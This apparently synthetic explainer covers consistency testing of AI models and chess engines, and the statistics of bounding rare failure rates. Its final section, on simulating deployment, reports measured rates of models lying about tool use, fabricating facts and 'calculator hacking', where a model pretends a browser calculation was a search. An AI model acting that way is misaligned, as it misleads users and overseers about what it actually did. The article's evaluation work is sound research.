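# Searching for rare self-contradictions in advanced AI models, and what it means to find none

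## What counts as a contradiction and how it is tested

Consistency testing can find mistakes in an AI system even when the tester does not know the right answers. The tester asks the system several related questions and checks whether the answers can all be true together. If they cannot, at least one is wrong. The method is most useful where a system does a task better than any person, because nobody can then check its answers one by one. Chess engines have played better than any person for decades. Forecasts are also hard to check, because nobody can mark a prediction about 2040 until that year.

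Contradictions become rarer as systems improve, and testers disagree about how to look for the ones that remain. Some draw questions at random, some steer the search towards questions likely to produce a contradiction, and some combine the two. Testers also disagree about what it means when a long search finds none. Understanding either dispute requires knowing what counts as a contradiction, how testers measure its size, and how often current models produce one.

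### The form of a rule

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the idea the form that later work has kept. Let $f$ be a model that turns an input $x$ into an output $f(x)$. The tester chooses a condition $P$ on inputs and a condition $Q$ on outputs, such that whenever $P$ holds of some inputs, $Q$ must hold of the correct answers to them, whatever those answers are. The model is consistent with respect to this pair if, for all inputs,

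$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \implies Q(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)).$$

A consistency rule pairs a condition $P$ on a set of inputs with a condition $Q$ on the model's outputs. The model violates the rule when the inputs satisfy $P$ but its outputs break $Q$. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team can't win the cup without surviving the group stage, so the second number should be at least as large as the first. Either the 50% is too high, the 40% is too low, or both, but we can't tell which from the violation alone.

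A person has to be able to check $P$ and $Q$, but doesn't need to be able to check the answers themselves. One violation proves that the model is inconsistent, but a proof of consistency would have to cover every input, and for many properties of neural networks nobody has an efficient way to do that.

Software engineers have long used this approach, called metamorphic testing, which Tsong Chen and two colleagues in Hong Kong described in a 1998 technical report. For example, an engineer testing a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 1.37, but can use the identity $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$ to check that the program gives the same result for 1.37 and $\pi - 1.37$. Fluri and colleagues present their method as a form of metamorphic testing. They extend it to problems whose correct answers are beyond human reach, whereas engineers usually use it because correct answers are difficult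 to obtain.

### Hard rules and soft rules

A hard rule has no exceptions, so every violation is a real error. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one, and turning a pawnless chess board around cannot change who is winning. A soft rule usually holds, or holds only if the tester has built the inputs properly, so someone has to examine each violation before calling it a mistake.

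Paraphrase tests apply a strict rule that two questions with the same meaning must have the same answer. Whether two questions have the same meaning, however, is a matter of judgement. Fluri and colleagues published an example that pairs a question about "at least 100 deaths" in a conflict with a reworded one about "no less than 100 casualties". Casualties often include the wounded, so a model could properly give the second a higher probability. They checked their paraphrases by hand, but acknowledge that some unsound ones may remain.

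*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collected 191 rules from the literature on language software and ran 36 of them in 561,297 tests on three language models (the programs behind chatbots). According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which recounts the same work, the models failed 18% of the tests on average and up to 80% for single rules. When the researchers checked 937 of the violations by hand, only about 62% were genuine. That false-alarm rate is tolerable when a model fails one test in five, but when it fails only one in ten thousand, a few badly built tests can account for every violation found.

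### Measuring the size of a violation

A model that assigns 50% to an event and 51% to its negation has broken a rule, but the error is so small that hardly anyone would care. Testers therefore use a violation score for each rule to measure how badly the outputs break it. Fluri and colleagues used four such scores for probability forecasts and numerical predictions, each ranging from 0 to 1.

| Rule | What it requires | Violation score |
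|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its negation sum to one | $\lvert \Pr(A) + \Pr(\neg A) - 1 \rvert$ |
| Paraphrase | Reworded questions get equal answers | Largest answer minus smallest |
| Monotonicity | A record or running total moves only one way over time | $(1-\rho)/2$ |
| Bayes' rule | $\Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A)$ | $\lvert \Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B) - \Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A) \rvert^{1/2}$ |

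In the monotonicity row, $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation between the model's predictions and the order they should follow. It is 1 when the predictions are in that order and −1 when they are exactly reversed.

As an example of the last row, let $A$ be a party winning a presidential election and $B$ the same party winning the popular vote. Suppose the model gives $\Pr(A) = 0.5$, $\Pr(B) = 0.4$, $\Pr(B \mid A) = 0.7$ and $\Pr(A \mid B) = 0.8$. The products $\Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B)$ and $\Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A)$ should both equal the probability of winning both, but they are $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ and $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. The gap is 0.03, and its square root is about 0.17.

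The researchers called a violation "strong" when its score passed 0.2, a cutoff that is much stricter for some rules than for others. Under negation, a pair of answers must sum to more than 120% or less than 80%. Under Bayes' rule, a gap of just over 0.04 between the products is enough, because the score is the square root of the gap. The cutoff is lenient for monotonicity. A 100-metre world record cannot get slower, but if a model predicts the record for five successive dates and puts two neighbouring dates in the wrong order, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the score is only 0.05. The percentage of tests on which a model is strongly inconsistent therefore means little unless the reader knows the rule, how violations are scored, and the cutoff.

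### Two sources of randomness

A failure rate is the probability that a test drawn from a stated distribution over inputs, called the reference distribution, yields a violation that scores above a chosen threshold. The rate means little unless the reference distribution is known, because changing that distribution can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

If a program always gives the same output for the same input, the only randomness in a test comes from which inputs are drawn. Language models usually also pick each word partly at random (a setting called temperature controls how much), so the same question can get 0.48 one time and 0.52 the next. A tester who asks each question only once may mistake this noise for a violation. Asking the same question many times and taking the median reduces the noise but doesn't test any new inputs. Drawing more inputs does, but it leaves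 each answer as noisy as before.

Fluri and colleagues took medians over three or six repeats. As a control, they also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, the same question four times instead of asking four paraphrases of it. About 6% of these sets showed a strong violation, compared with about 30% of the paraphrased sets, so noise accounted for less than a fifth of the violations they had found. They also argue that a model with very erratic outputs deserves to fail when the stakes are high. That seems right for a user who asks once and acts on the answer, but it doesn't settle how a tester should count such failures.

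### Chess as a test case

Chess has strict rules and engines far stronger than people, and tests are easy to run in large numbers. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Leela evaluates a position by exploring a tree of possible continuations. Each position it examines is called a node, so more nodes mean a longer search. The output is a number from −1 (certain loss) through 0 (draw) to 1 (certain win). The researchers fixed the search at 400 nodes and configured the engine to behave almost deterministically, so the only randomness that mattered was in which positions were sampled.

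Fluri and colleagues applied four checks. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. The evaluation should also stay the same after the move the engine recommends, apart from a tiny drift as the game nears its end. Swapping the two sides' positions should not change the evaluation, and neither should rotating or reflecting a board that has no pawns and no castling rights. For the first three checks, they drew 400,000 middle-game positions from a database of master games. Pawnless positions with many pieces are rare in real play, so for the fourth they generated 200,000 at random, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. The table gives the share of positions with a difference above each threshold.

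| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

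Small disagreements are common and large ones very rare. A rate of 0.03% on recommended moves is still about 120 positions, and these are bad errors. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move; once the move was on the board, the estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed mate. At the other corner of the table, 400,000 mirrored positions produced no difference above 0.75. That is a null result, a test campaign that finds no violation, and at that threshold random sampling gives no way of telling a very rare fault from an absent one. (A genetic search, which breeds new positions from the worst ones so far, turned up more of the large violations on rotated boards.)

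The researchers then used the recommended-move check while varying how many nodes the engine searched. The share of positions showing a difference of more than 0.05 was 53.9% with a single node, 19.5% at 400 nodes and 6.5% at 3,200. Going from 400 to 3,200 nodes therefore cut failures by a factor of three at that threshold. At the 0.25 threshold, the same increase cut them by a factor of 6.6, from 0.2% to 0.03%. The points lie close to a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. If the line continued, which nobody has checked, reducing that 0.03% to one in a million would take roughly five hundred times as many nodes.

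Stockfish, another leading engine, behaved similarly. It can judge a position with either a neural network or an older hand-written formula. Fluri and colleagues matched both versions to Leela's playing strength by giving the network about 81,000 nodes and the formula 4.1 million. The formula version was more consistent, even though its judgement of positions is weaker. This advantage vanished when they cut it to 81,000 nodes, and its share of differences above 0.5 on board transformations rose from 0.4% to 6.9%. Search depth seems to have mattered more for consistency than the quality of the initial judgement. Stockfish's rates are not directly comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish reports very likely wins as certain, which inflates the differences.

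A chess player objected in an online discussion that the premise was false, because Leela gives precise evaluations only after a long search and might play no better than a strong human at a few hundred nodes. On the objector's own computer, Leela evaluated both boards in one of the mirrored examples correctly after some 12,000 nodes, which took seconds. The researchers replied that, by a rough estimate, a 2021 version of Leela had a rating of 3000 with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000, well above any human player. They added that Leela's developers think recent versions are probably superhuman at 20 nodes. The objector then accepted that the engine was almost certainly superhuman at hundreds of nodes and upwards. The point about search length still has some force, because particular violations do disappear when the engine searches longer. The researchers also agreed that a position that causes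 a violation in one version may not do so in another, so a failure rate applies only to a particular model at a given setting.

### The first tests on language models

The same researchers tested language models against the rules in 2023, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. They wrote or collected 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. Between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the rate of strong violations fell from 52.6% to 10.9% on negation pairs, from 30.8% to 12.5% on paraphrase sets, from 42.0% to 16.0% on time series, and from 68.6% to 58.8% on Bayes tests. Many of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst negation failures came from overlooking the word "not". The violation rate barely improved on the Bayes tests, which tie four answers together, though it is high partly because of the square root in the test's score.

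In a test on bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues took 1,560 real criminal records, made versions of each that were clearly worse or better, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to release the suspect. In 78 cases (5%), the answer was more favorable to the suspect with the worse record. Only ten of these were flips between yes and no; the others involved an "undecided". The researchers think the rate was low because each case consisted of a few simple facts, to which a model can easily apply a simple rule. They stress that such a rule can be consistent and still be legally wrong. In a separate experiment on human-rights cases, rewording the fact to which a model gave most weight changed its verdicts far more often than rewording a random one.

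### A common unit for contradictions

The four scores have different scales, so adding a negation violation to a Bayes violation isn't meaningful. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) replaces them with a single quantity, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. Each probability serves as a price that the trader can move. Moving a price from $F$ to $p$ earns $\log p - \log F$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p) - \log(1-F)$ if it does not.

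Suppose a model gives 0.7 and 0.4 to two wordings of one question. The trader moves both prices to 0.555. If the event happens, the profit is $2\log 0.555 - \log 0.7 - \log 0.4 \approx 0.095$. If it does not, the profit is $2\log 0.445 - \log 0.3 - \log 0.6$, which is also about 0.095. No other price guarantees as much, so 0.095 is the arbitrage score. In general,

$$V = \max_{p}\,\min_{\omega}\,\sum_{i}\big[\log p_i(\omega) - \log F_i(\omega)\big],$$

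where $\omega$ runs over the outcomes that logic allows, and $p_i(\omega)$ and $F_i(\omega)$ are the probabilities that the trader's price and the model's price give to what happens on question $i$. If the model's answers are consistent the best guaranteed profit is zero. For negation the formula works out to

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{F(A)\,(1-F(\neg A))} + \sqrt{(1-F(A))\,F(\neg A)}\right).$$

Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to a question and its negation get an inconsistency score of about 0.010. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from summing to one, but they score 0.057 because a small change in probability near 0 or 1 is a large change in odds. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for a failed check at 0.01, about the score of the first pair, and applied it to ten rules covering negation, paraphrase, conjunctions, disjunctions and conditional probabilities. By this standard, OpenAI's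 o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of negation checks on questions from forecasting sites. That is much higher than GPT-4's 10.9%, but the test was also far stricter, since a pair summing to 120% would have scored about 0.04.

They then asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened. Across the models they tested, the combined arbitrage score correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and at 0.49 on questions from news articles. The correlation was strongest for the conditional probability rule, at 0.92 and 0.71. For negation it was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where models that did better on negation tended to forecast slightly worse. The sample of forecasters was small, and better models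 tend to be better at everything, which by itself would produce some of the correlation.

### How consistent current models are

How often a recent model contradicts itself depends heavily on whether related questions are asked in the same chat. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) tested three models, the largest of which was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For almost every combination of model and rule, answers given in separate chats broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. With all the questions in one chat, Gemini's rate dropped to 10%, and Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, failed one scenario in 30. The percentages are rough because there were only ten scenarios per rule, but the drop is too big to be sampling error.

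Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found the same thing with much more data. They asked fifteen models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. Each of the 100 cases had fourteen overlapping events, and the models were asked about each event in a separate session. A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens, and their score is the profit it guarantees per unit staked when prices stay fixed. This score equals the smallest amount by which the most-changed answer must move to make the whole set coherent. In one case the open model GPT-OSS-120B gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjoining ranges and 0.8167 to the two together. The separate answers add up to 0.7833, about 0.033 less than the combined one. Spread over three bets, that gap yields a sure profit of 0.011.

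Average incoherence ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundredfold difference, while the Brier scores differed by less than a tenth. When Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen events into one query, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to the level of rounding error. Adding an irrelevant note to the single questions usually raised it, even when the note was a remark about having had coffee that morning, and the worst notes raised it by an order of magnitude. Little of this was output noise, since 95% of the model's answers were identical on all five repeats.

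The strongest models in this literature appear in Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*. Each test described a situation with a hidden fact $z$, such as whether a newspaper is careful or careless, which the model had to infer from a track record. In separate calls Potash asked for the probability of an event $X$, for the probability of each state of the hidden fact, and for the probability of $X$ given each state. The law of total probability ties these together:

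$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z).$$

In one item, the newspaper is careful with probability 0.258. A factory closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the direct answer for the probability that the factory closes should be $0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$. Potash's violation score is the gap between the direct answer and this calculated value in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probabilities are near 0.5.

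OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12, or 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The gap exceeded 0.5 in two of 130 cases for GPT-6.1 Sol and four of 130 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, averaged 0.37 and exceeded 0.5 in 32 cases. Simple rules, such as probabilities summing to one, almost always held. When a model happened to reason longer over one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more consistent, whereas more reasoning had helped in chess.

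Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that come and go from gaps that stay. With $\bar r$ the average gap for one item over its three wordings and $\sigma^2$ the variance between wordings, the persistent part squared is the mean of $\bar r^2$ minus $\sigma^2/3$. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26. Gemini's persistent part was 0.28 and GLM's only 0.11, with an interval that reached zero. Averaging repeated answers would therefore help GLM a good deal and Gemini much less. (Each wording went to the model once, so $\sigma^2$ mixes the effect of wording with ordinary output noise.)

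Whether a test finds contradictions can depend entirely on which rule it checks. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts when tested in English. But their probability estimates reversed direction in 29% to 33% of tests where the probability should have moved in only one direction as a stated quantity increased. A tester who checked only the conjunction rule in English would have found no contradictions in any of the three models.

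### What passing does not show

A model can be consistent and still wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's probabilities are perfectly coherent but worthless. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the tests for negation, paraphrase and one of the rules on conditional probability. Real models may do something similar. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), models at first seemed to become more coherent with size, but further checks suggested that part of the trend came from larger models giving extreme answers more confidently, which the measure could not distinguish from real coherence.

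The gap between two answers that ought to agree cannot exceed the sum of their errors, so a large gap means at least one answer has a large error. Potash found that within every model, cases with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. A gap of zero does not show that the answers are right, because both can be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

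Passing one rule is also a poor guide to whether a model will pass the others, particularly after someone has worked on that rule. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise was five questions out of 104, and at a higher temperature paraphrase violations fell by five, so this is weak evidence that fixing one rule harms another. It is better evidence that the improvement did not carry over to paraphrases. Paleka and colleagues found something similar with a more elaborate method. They built a forecaster that generates related questions and adjusts its answers until no trader could profit from them. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on the other rules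 nor its accuracy reliably improved.

Training can also make a model more consistent on one kind of check and less consistent on another. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model on forecasting questions lowered its arbitrage score by 15% overall. The score fell by three quarters on conjunctions but rose by 46% on negation.

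## The view that only random samples give a failure rate

A tester who draws inputs at random from a stated reference distribution can say how often a model fails on that distribution, with known limits of error. A tester who picks inputs because they look troublesome may find much worse contradictions, but the share of those inputs that fail says little about ordinary ones. People who favour random sampling conclude that any claim about a failure rate has to rest on it. (Some methods tilt the sampling towards failures and then correct for the tilt by weighting, but they too start from a stated distribution.)

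The argument for this view is that random sampling requires few assumptions. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the model's size, training or inner workings. The samples must be independent and come from the reference distribution, and the tester must recognise a violation when one occurs. Hard consistency rules make the last condition easy to meet.

### The zero-failure bound

Let $p$ be the failure rate and $n$ the number of tests. Each test passes with probability $1-p$, so all of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

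$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. After 100 clean tests, the exact bound is 2.95% and the approximation is 3%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal treatment to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

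The chess engine Leela evaluated 400,000 mirrored positions without a difference above 0.75, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is $3/400{,}000$, or 7.5 in a million. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The 95% means that a tester who used this method on many models would set the bound too low at most one time in twenty, not that Leela's rate has a 95% chance of being below 7.5 in a million.

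The same reasoning applies to the worst violation in a sample. If more than a share $p$ of the distribution scored higher than that violation, all $n$ draws must have missed that share, which happens with probability below $(1-p)^n$. So with 95% confidence, at most $3/n$ of the distribution is worse than the worst violation found, and the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold in advance.

For Leela, the bound applies to middle-game positions from master games, searched to 400 nodes. It doesn't apply to odd positions that masters never reach. It also assumes that the 400,000 positions are independent, and if many came from the same games, the effective sample is smaller.

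### Some failures, and prior beliefs

When $k$ of the $n$ tests fail, the exact binomial interval of Clopper and Pearson, from 1934, gives a lower limit $p_L$ and an upper limit $p_U$. For 95% confidence they solve

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025.$$

If the true failure rate were at the lower limit, there would be a 1-in-40 chance of seeing $k$ or more failures, and at the upper limit there would be the same chance of seeing $k$ or fewer. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about $3.7/n$, a little more than $3/n$ because the interval splits its 5% between the two ends. If one mirrored position had crossed 0.75, the interval would have been 0.06 to 14 in a million. The roughly 120 recommended moves that changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5 give a proportionally much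 narrower interval, from 0.025% to 0.036%.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this interval to a single prompt, where the randomness comes from the model's choice of words. When a model has been trained to avoid harmful answers, plain sampling usually finds none, so the interval's lower limit is zero. The result still gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but it can't show that the model ever fails.

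A Bayesian tester starts from a probability distribution for $p$ itself and updates it. The usual choice is a beta distribution, with density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. After $k$ failures in $n$ tests, $a$ becomes $a+k$ and $b$ becomes $b+n-k$. A uniform prior has $a=b=1$, and after a clean run it gives

$$\Pr(p > x) = (1-x)^{n+1},$$

so the 95% point is again almost exactly $3/n$. Jeffreys' prior, with $a=b=\tfrac12$, puts more weight near zero and gives about $1.9/n$, or 4.8 in a million for Leela. The Bayesian may say outright that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, which is what most people want to hear. But the statement depends on the prior, and here a change between two standard priors moves the answer by more than a third.

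### How many tests a small rate needs

Halving the upper bound on the failure rate takes twice as many tests. The table gives the number of tests without a failure needed for each upper bound at 95% confidence, and the time they take at 100 tests a second.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests, none failing | Tests, one failing | Time for the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 5 minutes |
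| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 8 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 347 days |

Every consistency test needs at least two answers from the model. If a test costs one cent, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million costs $30,000, and ruling out one in a billion costs $30 million. A developer who finds a failure and retrains the model also has to start counting tests again, because the earlier tests were of a different model.

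### The limits that software engineers found

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language model developers did. The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over thirty years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what testing to that standard would take. Suppose a program handles $K$ inputs an hour and fails on each with probability $p$. The chance of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

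$$1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Kpt}.$$

A flight-control program that runs ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs on a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on the flight to one in a billion, $p$ must be about $2.8\times10^{-15}$. A tester would wait an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait would still be 114 years.

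Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then looked for ways around this, such as extrapolating from the fall in the failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In a program from an earlier experiment, the rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

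Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But a tester can't confirm independence without observing joint failures, which are too rare to observe. Failures were common enough to study when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and they found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Anyone who claimed a tiny contradiction rate for a panel of AI models on the grounds that they rarely err together would face the same difficulty.

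A system that receives inputs rarely but runs quickly can be practical to test, an exception that Butler and Finelli set aside because it doesn't apply to flight control. At a tenth of a second per test, meeting their standard takes 32 years for a system with one input an hour, but 16 days for a system with one input a month. An AI forecaster that an agency consults once a month is closer to this case than to flight control. Testers can also run thousands of identical copies of a language model, while Butler and Finelli thought the cost of fault-tolerant hardware would rarely allow more than ten. They also pointed out that deciding whether each output is correct often takes longer than producing it, but consistency rules largely remove that work. None of this helps much with a heavily used service, because one that answers a billion questions a day and fails on one in a billion will still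 fail about once a day.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by the Bayesian route. They assumed that a program fails at a constant unknown rate, with a flat prior on that rate. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t=t_0$ gives a probability of one half. However long a program has run without failure, it has only an even chance of running that long again without one, so a billion hours of failure-free testing are needed to give an even chance of a billion more. Likewise, under a uniform prior, after 400,000 chess positions without a violation, the next 400,000 are about as likely as not to contain one.

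A more confident prior changes the answer, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini considered a tester who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million more. Under one prior that allows this conclusion, the program already had a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, so the test raised the figure by only about four percentage points.

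They found the other sources of confidence weak too. If a development method has produced ten successes out of ten, and the tester began with no opinion of it, the chance that the next product succeeds is $11/12$. Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because testing finds the frequent faults first. In the test records of one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

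They advised against depending on software to be this reliable. They cited British nuclear guidelines, which forbid assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can support that figure with 30,000 demands without a failure. Later work has not removed the limit on what testing can show. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures but says that in practice the bound is not low enough for avionics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar problem in IEC 61508, an international safety standard that highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, yet acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

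These arguments don't count against random sampling for failure rates of about one in a million or higher. Below that, the number of samples needed rises quickly, and a better analysis of the same run with no failures can't reduce the upper bound on the rate without outside assumptions.

### Certified bounds over prompts

Some researchers now use the same statistics to certify language models. *Lumos* (2025) describes the procedure. The tester specifies a distribution of prompts and a requirement, such as that the model answers safely with probability at least 0.99 on prompts meant to elicit harm. The tester then draws $N$ independent prompts, counts the acceptable answers and reports an interval for the true probability. Earlier certifiers used the Clopper–Pearson interval. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) lists *Certifying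 Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) among the works that give such guarantees over a specified prompt distribution.

At 95% confidence, 299 prompts without a failure are enough to certify a success rate of at least 0.99. That is few prompts, but "certified" is a strong word for a result that still allows nearly one failure in a hundred.

Testers seldom have thousands of hand-written questions, so they often fill in templates, which raises a doubt about independence. Suppose a tester writes 50 templates, fills each in 200 ways and finds no violation in the 10,000 tests. The formula gives a bound of 0.03%. But if all the questions from one template tend to pass or fail together, the tester has really run 50 trials, and the bound is 5.8%. For cases in between, survey statisticians divide the number of tests by

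$$1+(s-1)\rho,$$

where $s$ is the number of tests per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same template. With $s=200$ and $\rho=0.1$, the 10,000 tests are worth about 480, for a bound of roughly 0.6%.

The tester can't estimate $\rho$ from a clean run, because every result is the same. The tester can get a rough idea from smaller violations, which are common enough to show whether they cluster. Writing more templates and using each one once is safer.

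If the tester picks a template and its filling afresh for every test, however, the draws are independent. The bound then holds for questions made from those 50 templates, but it would be a mistake to present it as a bound for forecasting questions in general. Kaur therefore asks for both approximately independent trials and test inputs that represent the use in question.

Eshra and colleagues' measurements show how much the choice of distribution matters. They used small language models to generate random prompts and estimated how often a target model's answer reached at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B did so on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary and on 0.93% of prompts built from another model's. Across their experiments, changing the source of the prompts changed the estimate by a factor of up to about 100. They warn that neither percentage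 estimates what happens in ordinary use.

### Simulating a deployment

The most direct answer to this problem is to draw the inputs from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a uniform sample of users' messages to an existing ChatGPT model, kept each conversation up to that message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations the same way and compared the rates.

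They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the three earlier models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real figures, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. The table shows some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

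| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

(In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search.)

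According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the real rate of a banned kind of content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction 12 times and the usual tests seven times. This is good evidence that prompts chosen for causing misbehavior are a poor guide to its frequency. However, the simulation was only about as accurate on average as assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It had the lower error in 11 of 20 categories and helped mainly where the rate had changed a lot.

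The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 in a sample of about 200,000 is roughly three cases. The exact 95% interval for that count reaches only to about 4.4 per 100,000, so sampling error cannot explain the miss. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the live one, including a different pipeline for generating replies. A binomial interval doesn't account for such errors, however large the sample.

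The researchers also measured how much error arises because people use a new model differently from the old one. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's, then compared the two sets of rates. They concluded that with a perfect simulation of the live setting, the largest error would still have been about 2.5-fold. The change in use therefore had a modest effect for these releases, but they warn that it could be much larger after a major change in what a model can do. Their sample left out business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so the rates don't cover those uses.

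Outside testers lack recent private data, but public data can partly replace it. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75-fold with the private data.

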